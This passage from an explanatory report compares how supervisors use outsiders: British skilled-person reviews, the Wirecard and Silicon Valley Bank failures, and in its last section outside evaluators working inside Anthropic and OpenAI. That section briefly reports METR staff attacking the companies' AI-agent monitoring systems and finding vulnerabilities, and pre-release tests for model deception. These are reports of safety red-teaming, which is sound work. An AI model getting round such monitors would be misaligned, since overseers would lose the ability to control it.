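Under section 166 of the Act, the supervisor can order a review by a skilled person, usually an accounting, consulting or law firm, when it wants to know something that the ordinary audit would not cover. The PRA uses this power, as does the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

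The FCA sets the scope of every review it orders, and the firm under review always pays. The firm usually appoints the reviewer too, subject to the FCA's approval. The FCA used the power in 31 cases in 2025/26 and appointed the reviewer itself in five. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 cases. Nineteen reviews finished during the year and cost £47.6 million in total, an average of £2.5 million each.

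The PRA ordered 14 reviews in 2025/26, half as many as the year before, and put their cost at £7.0 million, down from £22.2 million. Half of the 14 were about controls and risk management. The firms contracted with the reviewers in all 14 cases, whereas the PRA had done so itself in five cases the year before. *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*, which covers March to May 2026, lists four reviews, including one in which the PRA contracted with the reviewer directly.

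The two authorities' costs should not be added together, because the FCA counts reviews that finished during the year, including some that began earlier, while the PRA counts those it ordered, and only six of its 14 had finished. The PRA says the number and type of reviews vary from year to year, so the fall may not mean it has lost interest in them.

Even so, the difference from Switzerland is large. The PRA's own operating costs were £350 million in 2025/26, so skilled persons made up about 2% of the combined cost of the PRA and skilled persons, down from about 6% the year before. The Swiss figure for audit firms in banking was 46%. The British percentages leave out auditors' written reports and cover insurers as well as banks, but the gap fits the way each supervisor uses outsiders. The PRA hires them for particular problems, while FINMA depends on them for routine supervision.

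| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who sets the task | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss regulatory audit | The bank | FINMA's rules and the audit firm's risk analysis; at the largest banks, FINMA in discussion with the audit firm | The bank |
| Swiss mandatary | FINMA | FINMA | The supervised firm |
| British auditor's written report | The bank, which uses its ordinary auditor | The PRA | The bank |
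| Skilled person, usual route | The firm, with the regulator's approval | The regulator | The firm |
| Skilled person, direct route | The regulator | The regulator | The firm |

The supervised firm pays in every case, so who pays does not distinguish a weak arrangement from a strong one. The more important differences are who can choose and replace the outsider and who decides what the outsider examines. The Swiss regulatory audit gives the supervisor the least control over both, although supervisors depend on it most.

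### Two missing powers

As the 2015 paper described them, the United States and Hong Kong each lacked something that makes these arrangements work. American auditors did not have the safe harbour that British auditors had. American supervisors met audit firms often and could encourage them to look at a particular subject, but had no legal power to add it to the audit. Supervisors could therefore learn a good deal informally, but only if auditors were willing to risk speaking without a safe harbour.

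Hong Kong's supervisor could commission reports from external auditors, much as the PRA can. But this right was less useful because the supervisor could not reject a bank's choice of auditor, so the bank could pick one whose reports the supervisor would not trust. The IMF accepted that the supervisor had found ways to work around this gap, but still recommended changing the law.

### Do closer links make banks safer?

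Masciandaro (2016), in *Banking Supervision Outsourcing*, used 22 indicators to build an index of how far each country involves external auditors in supervision. Masciandaro and Romelli (2017), in *Banking Supervision and External Auditors*, applied an index of this involvement to 142 countries and found that those with more auditor involvement were less likely to have a financial crisis.

This is encouraging, but a later version of the research supports it less. Masciandaro, Peia and Romelli (2019) compared 115 countries using nine yes-or-no questions from World Bank surveys of 2007 and 2012. Countries that went on to have a banking crisis in 2007–08 had scored slightly lower in 2007, but the difference was not statistically significant.

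The nine questions also make it hard to find a difference. A country gets one point for each measure, such as requiring an audit of every commercial bank, publishing the audit report and letting the supervisor meet the auditor without the bank's approval. The average score in 2007 was already 7.7 out of 9, and 68% of countries scored 8 or 9. None of the questions is about who chooses or pays the auditor, or whether the auditor does the supervisor's on-site work. Switzerland could therefore score the same as a country where the supervisor only reads the audit report.

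The 2019 paper better explains why a supervisor would want an auditor. In its model, the supervisor sees the number of a bank's operations that are safe and sound, *e* + *θ*, where *e* is the bank's effort to follow the rules and *θ* is the quality of its environment, such as the state of the economy. When the number is low, the supervisor cannot tell whether the bank was careless or unlucky. The auditor judges the environment correctly with probability *r*, which is more than one half.

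Suppose that, after a bad year, the supervisor thinks carelessness and bad luck equally likely. If *r* is 0.8 and the auditor's report indicates carelessness, the probability of carelessness rises from 50% to 80%. If *r* is only 0.55, it rises to 55%, so the report was hardly worth paying for. In the model, the supervisor should use auditors more when their work is better and adds more to the credibility of supervision, and less when using them has greater drawbacks, including expense and damage to the supervisor's reputation if the auditor sides with the bank.

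Masciandaro and colleagues then looked at which countries had raised their scores between the two surveys. Countries that had given their central bank a larger role in supervision were more likely to have raised them, perhaps because central banks new to the job needed the auditors' expertise. Countries whose supervisors took more action against auditors were also more likely to have raised them. These results help to explain why governments involve auditors, but provide little evidence on whether banks become safer.

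The best evidence on safety comes from Balakrishnan and colleagues. They asked the European Central Bank and the bank supervisors of all 28 countries then in the European Union where and when the law began to require auditors to give supervisors private information or explicit assurance on figures such as capital ratios. Countries adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare how banks changed after a new law with how other banks changed over the same period. Their data covered 3,161 banks from 2009 to 2018.

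Counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a deal fails to pay, fell by about 6.6% at the affected banks. Non-performing loans, which are in or close to default, fell by over 2%. The price of insuring against the banks' default also fell. Before the laws, risk had followed similar trends at both groups of banks, which makes it less likely that the affected banks were already getting safer.

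Other reforms of the period could still explain some of the change, so the researchers examined the British rule on written reports. They found that risk fell only at the banks above the £50 billion threshold. They acknowledge that this test is weaker if other new rules also applied only to large banks. The Bank of England's annual stress tests, which started in 2014, covered only the largest lenders, so the British result may not be due to the auditors alone.

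Risk also fell more in countries where auditors and supervisors had to meet, and in those where the supervisor had fewer staff. Both findings fit the case for a fourth line. An auditor's information seems most useful to a supervisor that could not have collected it alone.

But supervisors in the affected countries also made fewer on-site examinations. This saves resources if the auditors' reports let them skip visits that would have found nothing. The IMF's experience in Switzerland is a reason for caution, because an auditor's compliance check can replace a visit without covering the same questions. The fall in measured risk suggests that making fewer visits did little harm on average, though the measures might not detect a badly run bank whose loans were still performing.

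The laws also raised audit fees, and they reduced the affected banks' loan growth and profitability over the next three years. Some of the borrowers these banks turned away may have gone to lenders outside the banking system, which would have moved part of the risk to firms that bank supervisors do not examine.

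## Wirecard, 2020: how the auditor and the supervisor missed a fraud

Wirecard was a German payments company and a member of the DAX, then an index of 30 leading German shares. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, had spent part of 2019 acting against people who doubted those accounts. Prosecutors blame senior managers for the fraud, so this is the kind of case where Turner would look to auditors and regulators as the next layer of defence.

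### Profits from partners in Asia

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. It said that where it had no licence, partner firms processed the payments and owed it a commission. Most of this partner business supposedly ran through three firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to *Wirecard-Prozess*, an Ostfriesen-Zeitung report on the criminal trial in Munich. In Wirecard's accounts, most of the profit came from these partners.

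Wirecard said that the commissions went into escrow accounts in Asia instead of its ordinary bank accounts, and that a trustee held them there as security in case shoppers demanded refunds. This made a fraud easier to hide. A company that invents sales normally has to explain why no cash comes in, but Wirecard could point to a growing balance held by the trustee.

In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said the court had found no sign that the partner business had ever existed.

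### Five years of warnings

The *Financial Times* began to question Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. On 30 January 2019 it reported allegations that staff in Singapore had forged contracts to inflate revenue, and the share price fell sharply.

BaFin responded on 18 February by banning new short positions in Wirecard shares for two months. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. BaFin had never imposed such a ban for a single company before, and it said it was protecting confidence in the market. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

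In October 2019 the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversaw the company's managers, then hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, because it had not received the necessary records. It also lacked adequate evidence for about €1 billion of the escrow cash.

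By June 2020, €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money was supposedly in the Philippines. Two banks there told EY that month that the documents showing the balances were false. EY informed BaFin, which notified the public prosecutor on 18 June. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

### The check that EY did not make

Auditors routinely check a company's cash by writing to the bank that holds the account. The bank must reply directly to them, and the company must not handle the reply, because it could alter or replace it.

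The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about the money Wirecard claimed to have there, which was up to €1 billion. EY had instead accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. A letter to the bank would probably have revealed that the money was missing. The account was supposedly in the trustee's name, so the bank might have refused to answer without the trustee's permission, but if the trustee had withheld permission, EY would have had a good reason not to approve the accounts.

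EY has argued that the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties around the world and aimed to deceive the auditor. This is a fair defence of an auditor who receives a convincing forgery from what looks like a bank, but it is weaker for the earlier years if EY did not ask the bank at all. The discovery in 2020 also suggests that detecting the fraud required no sophisticated method, since the banks' own replies exposed it.

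### Who was responsible for the accounts

BaFin supervised Wirecard's subsidiary, Wirecard Bank, but did not supervise the whole group in the same way, because it classed the parent company as a technology company rather than a financial holding company. The German rule that a bank's auditor must report serious matters to BaFin likewise did not extend to the parent company. Arndorfer and Minto designed their regulatory triangle for banks and insurers, so it too might have covered only Wirecard Bank, while the false profits were in the group's accounts.

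BaFin did have some responsibility for the parent as a listed company. It policed trading in the shares and shared enforcement of accounting rules with a private association, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP). The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that coordinates national market supervisors, examined this division of labour in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

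FREP examined company accounts first, and companies took part voluntarily. It conducted about 80 to 100 full examinations a year, usually with a team of five, two of whom did most of the work. BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company, but could conduct an examination itself only in certain cases, such as when the company refused to cooperate, the company rejected FREP's findings, or there were serious doubts about FREP's work. Only BaFin could order a company to publish an error.

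FREP considered the voluntary arrangement a strength, because companies could discuss their accounts with it as equals. In 15 years, companies had refused to cooperate in only 33 of 1,537 examinations. That level of cooperation is good for correcting honest mistakes, but a company that has invented its revenue may also cooperate and hand over forged documents.

### What ESMA found

FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts in 2015 and 2016 and found no error. ESMA concluded that FREP should have looked more closely at items central to the business, such as the money customers owed. FREP did not sufficiently investigate the allegations that whistleblowers and journalists made during the examination.

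FREP then did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 and 2017. It always examined a company if it saw concrete signs of false accounts, but it did not treat the press reports as one. It also selected 40% of a pool of higher-risk companies at random each year. ESMA thought the press reports should have raised Wirecard's chance of selection. But even a company in the pool for three years running would have had a 22% chance of never being selected from it (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), leaving aside the other ways FREP chose companies.

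In 2019 BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The newspaper had questioned the partner business early in 2019, but the two bodies did not extend the examination to it until October. ESMA also criticised FREP for sometimes being slow to contact relevant people or act on the information it received.

BaFin could take over the examination if it had substantial doubts about how FREP was conducting it, but ESMA found that BaFin neither requested nor received precise enough information to judge this. Secrecy rules sometimes also hindered the exchange of information. The two bodies disagreed about their roles if they suspected fraud. Both said they had no power to order a forensic investigation. The prosecutor had that power, but both thought they needed strong evidence before referring a case.

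Another barrier was that Germany's audit oversight body could not tell FREP or BaFin if it concluded that an auditor had broken the audit rules. The people examining Wirecard's accounts might therefore not have learned of known faults in EY's audit. FREP had referred about 245 cases to the oversight body over 15 years, usually because an auditor had approved accounts that contained an error.

Teams within BaFin also failed to share information. The team responsible for accounts did not know about some relevant press articles, even ones followed by sharp falls in Wirecard's share price. Other teams knew of a complaint that should have raised doubts about the accounts, but thought it concerned only them. Some staff in the market-abuse team had traded in securities related to Wirecard. ESMA regarded this as a possible conflict of interest, because that team supplied information to the people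 checking the accounts.

The investor association BETTER FINANCE (2020) objected that ESMA had not looked into BaFin's handling of the newspaper's warnings. The objection is only partly fair, because ESMA did criticise BaFin and FREP for neglecting press reports when they chose what to examine. However, ESMA limited its review to financial reporting and did not assess the short-selling ban or the complaint against the journalists.

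### The parliamentary inquiry

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, asked a committee of inquiry to find out, among other things, whether BaFin could or should have recognised wrongdoing earlier. The committee heard from about 100 witnesses. Its final report, which the Bundestag (2021) published on 22 June 2021, is about 4,500 pages long.

The committee heavily criticised EY for repeatedly approving the accounts. One member, the Social Democrat Cansel Kiziltepe, said that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud", according to the Daily Herald. Kiziltepe was also defending the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, a party colleague whose ministry oversaw BaFin. Opposition members had an incentive to criticise him, with an election a few months away. Their separate 675-page report blamed the authorities for systematic failure despite many early signs, according to Bloomberg Law's *German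 ‘Siege Mentality’ Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021).

The two criticisms are compatible. EY had the simplest way to discover that the cash was missing, and public warnings should have prompted BaFin to ask whether EY had used it.

### Sanctions, lawsuits and the trial

The audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine, which was tiny compared with the missing €1.9 billion.

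Investors and Wirecard's insolvency administrator have sued EY for damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2025 that shareholders' claims for damages against Wirecard itself rank behind those of ordinary creditors. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* reported a year later that 50,000 shareholders would probably get nothing from the company.

The criminal trial began in December 2022. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been in custody since July 2020 and denies the charges. He says that the partner business was real and that others, led by the sales director Jan Marsalek, diverted the profits without his knowledge. Marsalek disappeared in 2020. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the prosecution's account, while the former chief accountant denies taking part. Prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion.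 As of early December 2026, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, though further delays were possible.

### The 2021 reform

Germany's law to strengthen the integrity of its financial market (FISG), most of which took effect in July 2021, ended the division of accounting enforcement. Since January 2022, BaFin alone has examined the accounts of listed companies, and it can demand information from third parties and conduct forensic investigations. It may also tell the public earlier what it is examining. The government replaced BaFin's president with Mark Branson, who had run the Swiss supervisor, FINMA.

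The law required listed companies to change their audit firm at least every ten years. It also raised the cap on a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the cap for gross negligence. Gatekeeper theory depends on this kind of liability, and the old cap was only about 0.2% of the missing cash.

These changes address several of the faults ESMA found. BaFin no longer has to wait for a private panel, and it can investigate suspected fraud further by itself. But the law cannot make its staff believe a newspaper over a successful company, and in 2019 BaFin wrongly believed the company when using the powers it already had.

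### Would closer contact have helped?

A meeting between BaFin and EY in February 2019, just after the report on Singapore, might have exposed the fraud if BaFin had asked who had confirmed the escrow balance. EY would have had to answer that the evidence came from the trustee and from Wirecard. BaFin could then have pressed EY to write to the bank before approving the 2018 accounts that April. The bank's reply might have ended the fraud more than a year earlier, before some of the investors and lenders had put in their money.

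A more general conversation could have done harm. If EY had told BaFin that it had approved the accounts for years and found no proof of the allegations, and BaFin had told EY that it suspected short sellers of manipulating the market, each would have become more confident, although neither had checked with the bank. No public evidence shows that EY relied on BaFin's ban when it approved the 2018 accounts, but everyone in the market could see from the ban that BaFin was worried about Wirecard's critics.

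A supervisor who simply accepts the auditor's opinion finds nothing new, like the examiner in the invented 100-fault example who read only internal audit's reports. If the auditor also checks less carefully because the supervisor seems satisfied, the two together find less than the auditor would alone.

The auditor and the supervisor therefore have to discuss evidence, and at least one of them has to obtain some that the company did not supply. Otherwise, both may accept the same forged documents.

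KPMG's special audit came closer to uncovering the fraud than anything BaFin or EY had done before 2020. Wirecard chose and paid both KPMG and EY, so payment alone does not explain the different results. KPMG had the narrower task of testing specific allegations, and when evidence was missing, it said so instead of accepting a substitute. British supervisors can order such a review from a skilled person. If BaFin had ordered one for the whole group in February 2019, when it banned short selling, the work could have started eight months sooner.

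## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: problems found but not corrected

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in Santa Clara, California, served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It failed on 10 March 2023. Its federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, had been documenting problems at the bank since at least 2018, whereas Wirecard's auditor and supervisor had overlooked missing cash for years. When SVB closed, 31 of the Federal Reserve's formal findings were still open.

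### How the bank failed

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as its customers raised money from investors and deposited it. The bank put most of this money into US government bonds and mortgage-backed securities with long maturities.

Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5% interest. If new ten-year bonds then pay 4.5%, the old one will sell for only about $76. A bank that waits ten years still gets its $100 back, so accounting rules let it ignore the fall in value if it intends and is able to hold the bond to maturity. According to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, SVB's "held-to-maturity" securities had unrealised losses of US$15.2 billion at the end of 2022. The bank's entire equity capital was US$15.5 billion.

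SVB could wait only if depositors left their money in the bank. Federal insurance normally stops at US$250,000 per customer, and over 94% of SVB's deposits by value were uninsured. Uninsured depositors had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and many belonged to the same network of companies and investors.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold US$21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of US$1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than US$40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over US$100 billion more the day after. Together these sums came to about 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. California's bank regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

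The bank's own three lines of defence had performed badly. In 2022 managers removed the hedges that protected it against rising interest rates. When SVB exceeded its limit for long-term interest-rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions about deposits and kept the bonds. Internal audit had reported faults in the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. One director told supervisors that year that controls always lag growth.

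### Thirty-one open findings

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review three days after SVB failed. Fed staff who had not supervised the bank completed it by 28 April 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they wrote it quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

Fed examiners issue two grades of finding. A bank has a reasonable time to deal with a "matter requiring attention", but must deal with a "matter requiring immediate attention" at once. SVB had about three times as many open findings as similar banks, and 12 of the 31 were urgent. The Federal Reserve listed them all, apart from four on consumer protection:

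| Raised | Findings | Of which urgent | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 1 | 0 | Second-line oversight of technology |
| June 2020 | 2 | 1 | Fixing security weaknesses; access to systems |
| February 2021 | 4 | 2 | IT assets, suppliers, data governance, data protection |
| August 2021 | 2 | 0 | Lending procedures; risk ratings of loans |
| November 2021 | 6 | 2 | Liquidity: project plan, oversight, stress tests, deposit types, limits, emergency funding |
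| May 2022 | 3 | 3 | Board, internal audit, risk-management programme |
| June 2022 | 2 | 0 | Compliance monitoring and sanctions, under anti-money-laundering rules |
| August 2022 | 1 | 0 | Stress method for loan losses |
| October 2022 | 4 | 2 | Access to systems |
| November 2022 | 2 | 0 | Interest-rate model; trust services |
| December 2022 | 3 | 1 | Information security, cyber risk, systems development |
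| January 2023 | 1 | 1 | Risks from suppliers |

Fifteen of the findings concerned technology, data or suppliers, which had little to do with the run. Seven concerned interest rates or liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it). In the six liquidity findings of November 2021, examiners came close to identifying what later went wrong. They wrote that the bank's main stress test was too mild, that it did not properly separate different kinds of depositor, and that it had not tested its emergency funding enough. Sixteen months later, SVB could not move its securities quickly enough to borrow against them at the Fed.

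Supervisors issued their only open finding on interest rates four months before the bank failed. It was not urgent and concerned an unreliable model rather than the bonds themselves. Examiners had seen the bank exceed its interest-rate limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but had raised this only in written advisories or in conversation. Supervisors therefore found many of SVB's faults but did not fully appreciate the most dangerous one.

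### Why the findings did not lead to action

A larger and more experienced team took over SVB's supervision in 2021, when the bank outgrew the Fed's programme for regional banks. By late 2021 the new team was considering a lower rating for the bank's governance. But the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only months earlier, and officials decided to spend another six months collecting evidence. They downgraded the rating in August 2022.

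Supervisors planned to put SVB under a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that sets out what a bank must fix. Drafting it involved the San Francisco Fed, two groups of staff at the Fed's Board in Washington and the California regulator. It was still a draft after more than seven months, when the bank failed. Staff had also told SVB in 2021 to expect a memorandum about its technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

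Supervisors were just as slow to act on liquidity. From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of stress, as measured by its own test. At the end of August it was about US$18 billion short. Both the bank and its supervisors called this an "operational" shortfall, blaming weak arrangements for turning assets into cash. In October managers changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the amount required by about US$13 billion. Supervisors planned to look into the change in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was SVB's parent company) calls the shortfall an apparent breach of the rules and says an urgent finding, directing the bank to raise more liquidity immediately, would have been appropriate.

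The Fed had stronger tools than it used, unlike FINMA, which had lacked legal force against Credit Suisse. Fed supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action to limit SVB's risk-taking or make it hire an outside reviewer. In September 2022 the Fed restricted the group from some acquisitions, but that did nothing about the bonds or the deposits. SVB's supervisors mostly did not use their legal powers, contrary to the assumption in the invented 100-fault example that an examiner with such powers would use them.

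The Fed's reviewers partly blamed policy. A 2018 law had relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, and staff said in interviews that they then felt pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. The interviews should be read with some caution, since staff who acted slowly had a reason to blame pressure from above, but they are consistent with the decisions of 2021, when officials twice held back from stronger action.

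### The inspector general and the GAO

The inspector general was more critical of how the Fed had used its examiners. A planning model designed for small banks recommended 4,870 hours of work on SVB in 2019, of which only 50 were for liquidity. Examiners spent more total hours than recommended, but fewer than in earlier years, when the bank was smaller. At the start of the pandemic the Fed classed SVB as low risk because its technology customers seemed safe, and supervisors cancelled five examinations while the bank was growing fast.

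Information also failed to get from one part of the Fed to another. In June 2022 its surveillance staff named SVB's parent as one of the institutions with the highest unrealised losses and put it on a watch list. In their letter to the bank two months later, the examiners still treated its large holdings of cash and bonds as a source of safety. They put off a full review of interest-rate risk to deal with governance first. In February 2023 staff told the Fed's governors that the unrealised losses had reached 110% of SVB's capital. Arndorfer and Minto wanted auditors and supervisors to share such facts, but here the examiners had a warning from their own colleagues and did not change their approach.

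SVB's chief executive also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. The inspector general heard of no case in which his seat had influenced supervision. After discussing the downgrade, officials considered removing him from the board but kept him on because his departure might have revealed the bank's condition.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Supervision* (March 2024) that examiners had generally followed the rules for telling SVB about their concerns. But the Fed's procedures for moving on to enforcement were often unclear and lacked measurable criteria. The law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls far enough. GAO considers this too late, because capital is slow to reflect trouble, and it asked Congress to add triggers such as interest-rate risk or poor management.

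In November 2024 GAO issued a second report under the same title, based on interviews with 109 examiners and documents from 60 institutions. GAO found that the Fed, unlike the other bank regulators, had no enforceable standards on governance and risk management. The Fed had also never finished an early-intervention rule that Congress had required by January 2012.

### What KPMG's opinion covered

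KPMG had audited SVB since 1994. It completed its audit of the 2022 accounts 14 days before the collapse and gave them a clean opinion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), KPMG had certified for the two previous years that the accounts presented the bank's financial condition fairly, that the bank's controls over financial reporting were effective, and that KPMG had followed the profession's standards.

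None of this amounts to an opinion that the bank was safe, but American auditors must also consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over the following year. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, accuses KPMG of failing to acknowledge at least six factors, all known to the firm, that could threaten SVB's survival. KPMG stands by its audits.

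It would be harsh to expect an auditor to predict a run of unprecedented speed. The investors who sued KPMG had a better argument about the held-to-maturity bonds, because how SVB treated these bonds is an accounting question. They alleged that KPMG accepted management's word that SVB could hold the bonds to maturity without properly analysing whether this was true. In KPMG's defence, accounting rules require banks to disclose the market value of such bonds, so investors could work out the loss.

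If KPMG had rejected the treatment in February 2023, the rejection might only have started the run two weeks earlier. A challenge one year earlier would have been more useful, because the unrealised loss on these bonds was then about US$1.3 billion, which the bank could have absorbed.

In June 2025 the court allowed investors to pursue a first claim against KPMG that did not require them to prove intent. In August 2026 it also allowed a fraud claim, with about 300 new allegations that drew on KPMG's internal files. A judge must assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling was not a finding against KPMG. The firm agreed in November 2026 to pay US$224.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the case continues against other defendants, according to Claims Journal's *Investors Settle With KPMG Over Silicon Valley Bank Collapse* (2026). Senate staff wrote in September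 2025 that KPMG had so far faced "no meaningful consequences" from the audit regulator.

### Earlier action or fewer findings

After the failure, GAO recommended making supervisors act sooner, but little had changed by 2026. Fed staff told GAO in August 2026 that they were still evaluating the procedures for escalation, though they had trained examiners in 2025 to write better findings. Congress had not added the new triggers by February. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, built better systems for tracking its recommendations. But it withdrew its 2023 proposal for corporate governance standards, and the Fed's chair cited that withdrawal in May 2025 when explaining why the Fed was still weighing its options.

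Others thought examiners were raising too many minor matters. A witness argued in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the Fed had concentrated on compliance processes, governance and "immaterial risks", and had not ranked its findings by importance. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC moved in this direction, proposing to limit formal findings largely to breaches of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The next month the Fed published instructions telling examiners to put material financial risks first and spend less time on processes and paperwork. Barr, by then an ordinary governor, warned that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before risks built up.

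SVB provides evidence for both sides. Almost half of its open findings were about technology, data and suppliers, while the review of interest-rate risk was repeatedly postponed. The inspector general also concluded that the supervisory team from 2021 onwards had focused too much on risk-management processes and too little on the bank's finances. Fewer findings, better ranked by importance, might have helped.

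But a test of material harm could have lengthened the delay. In 2021 SVB was reporting record earnings, and its examiners already thought they needed more evidence before they could downgrade it. They had found faults of process, in the stress tests and the board's oversight, which became visible in the bank's finances only when interest rates rose. A narrower standard would probably work only if examiners could treat losses that had not happened yet as material harm, such as the loss on the bank's bonds if rates rose by three percentage points.

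## Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026: outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, invited third-party evaluators to work inside the companies and study their models and safety practices. The evaluators began work in the autumn of 2026. They are probably AI companies' closest equivalent to Arndorfer and Minto's fourth line, but they lack the legal powers that SVB's examiners had and were slow to use.

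### Three lines in an AI company

In 2022 Schuett could find no concrete plan for using the three lines in an AI company, so he wrote one. In the first line, the counterpart of the bank's lending officer is the research lead, who runs a project and manages its risks, or the manager of an AI product at a big technology company. The executives in charge of research or products have ultimate responsibility. The first line might search databases of past AI incidents for risks, then reduce those risks by training a model further on carefully chosen data or by letting customers use it only through a controlled interface. In the second line, a chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal audit is the third line, as at a bank.

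Schuett mentioned Arndorfer and Minto's fourth line and Leech and Hanlon's five lines, but doubted that such changes necessarily improve the model. He repeated Davies and Zhivitskaya's points that more lines could make the model too complicated and that firms and regulators did not want structural changes. He also listed the criticism that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. This criticism applies even more to an outsider who works from documents the company has selected.

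In 2023 Schuett argued in a second paper, *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function*, that the leading AI developers should have internal auditors who report to the board and whom whistleblowers could contact. He regarded internal audit as one more layer of defence, not a complete solution. Much of the later debate has been about outsiders, especially what they may see and publish, and little of it has been about the number of lines of defence.

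### From testing before release to working on site

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mainly before a release. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of several dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, deception and planning laboratory work.

Such tests can come too late, because a developer may use a new model for months to write its own software before any customer sees it. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) made this objection in a January 2025 post listed on its *Updates* page. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems.

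METR tried a broader kind of review in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report, and the companies approved which private information it could disclose. METR designed the review to assess whole companies and to recur periodically, whether or not they were releasing a model. Bank audits similarly recur every year, whatever products the bank has launched.

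METR also sent individuals into companies for short assignments. One employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026. One of its employees worked there for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they also found several new vulnerabilities.

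In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes and attacks the proposal. Amodei wanted every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trained them. As a precedent, he cited banks where supervisors work alongside employees.

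OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Both companies also promised, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

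Anthropic made this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

Access to a company's own systems can overcome the problem Schuett described. Wirecard's auditor accepted documents from the company and its trustee. An evaluator who can search internal records doesn't have to rely on what managers choose to hand over. Anthropic could still keep something out of those records, but it would have to hide it from its own risk staff as well.

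Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR relies mainly on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does receive something of value from the companies it assesses: large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models.

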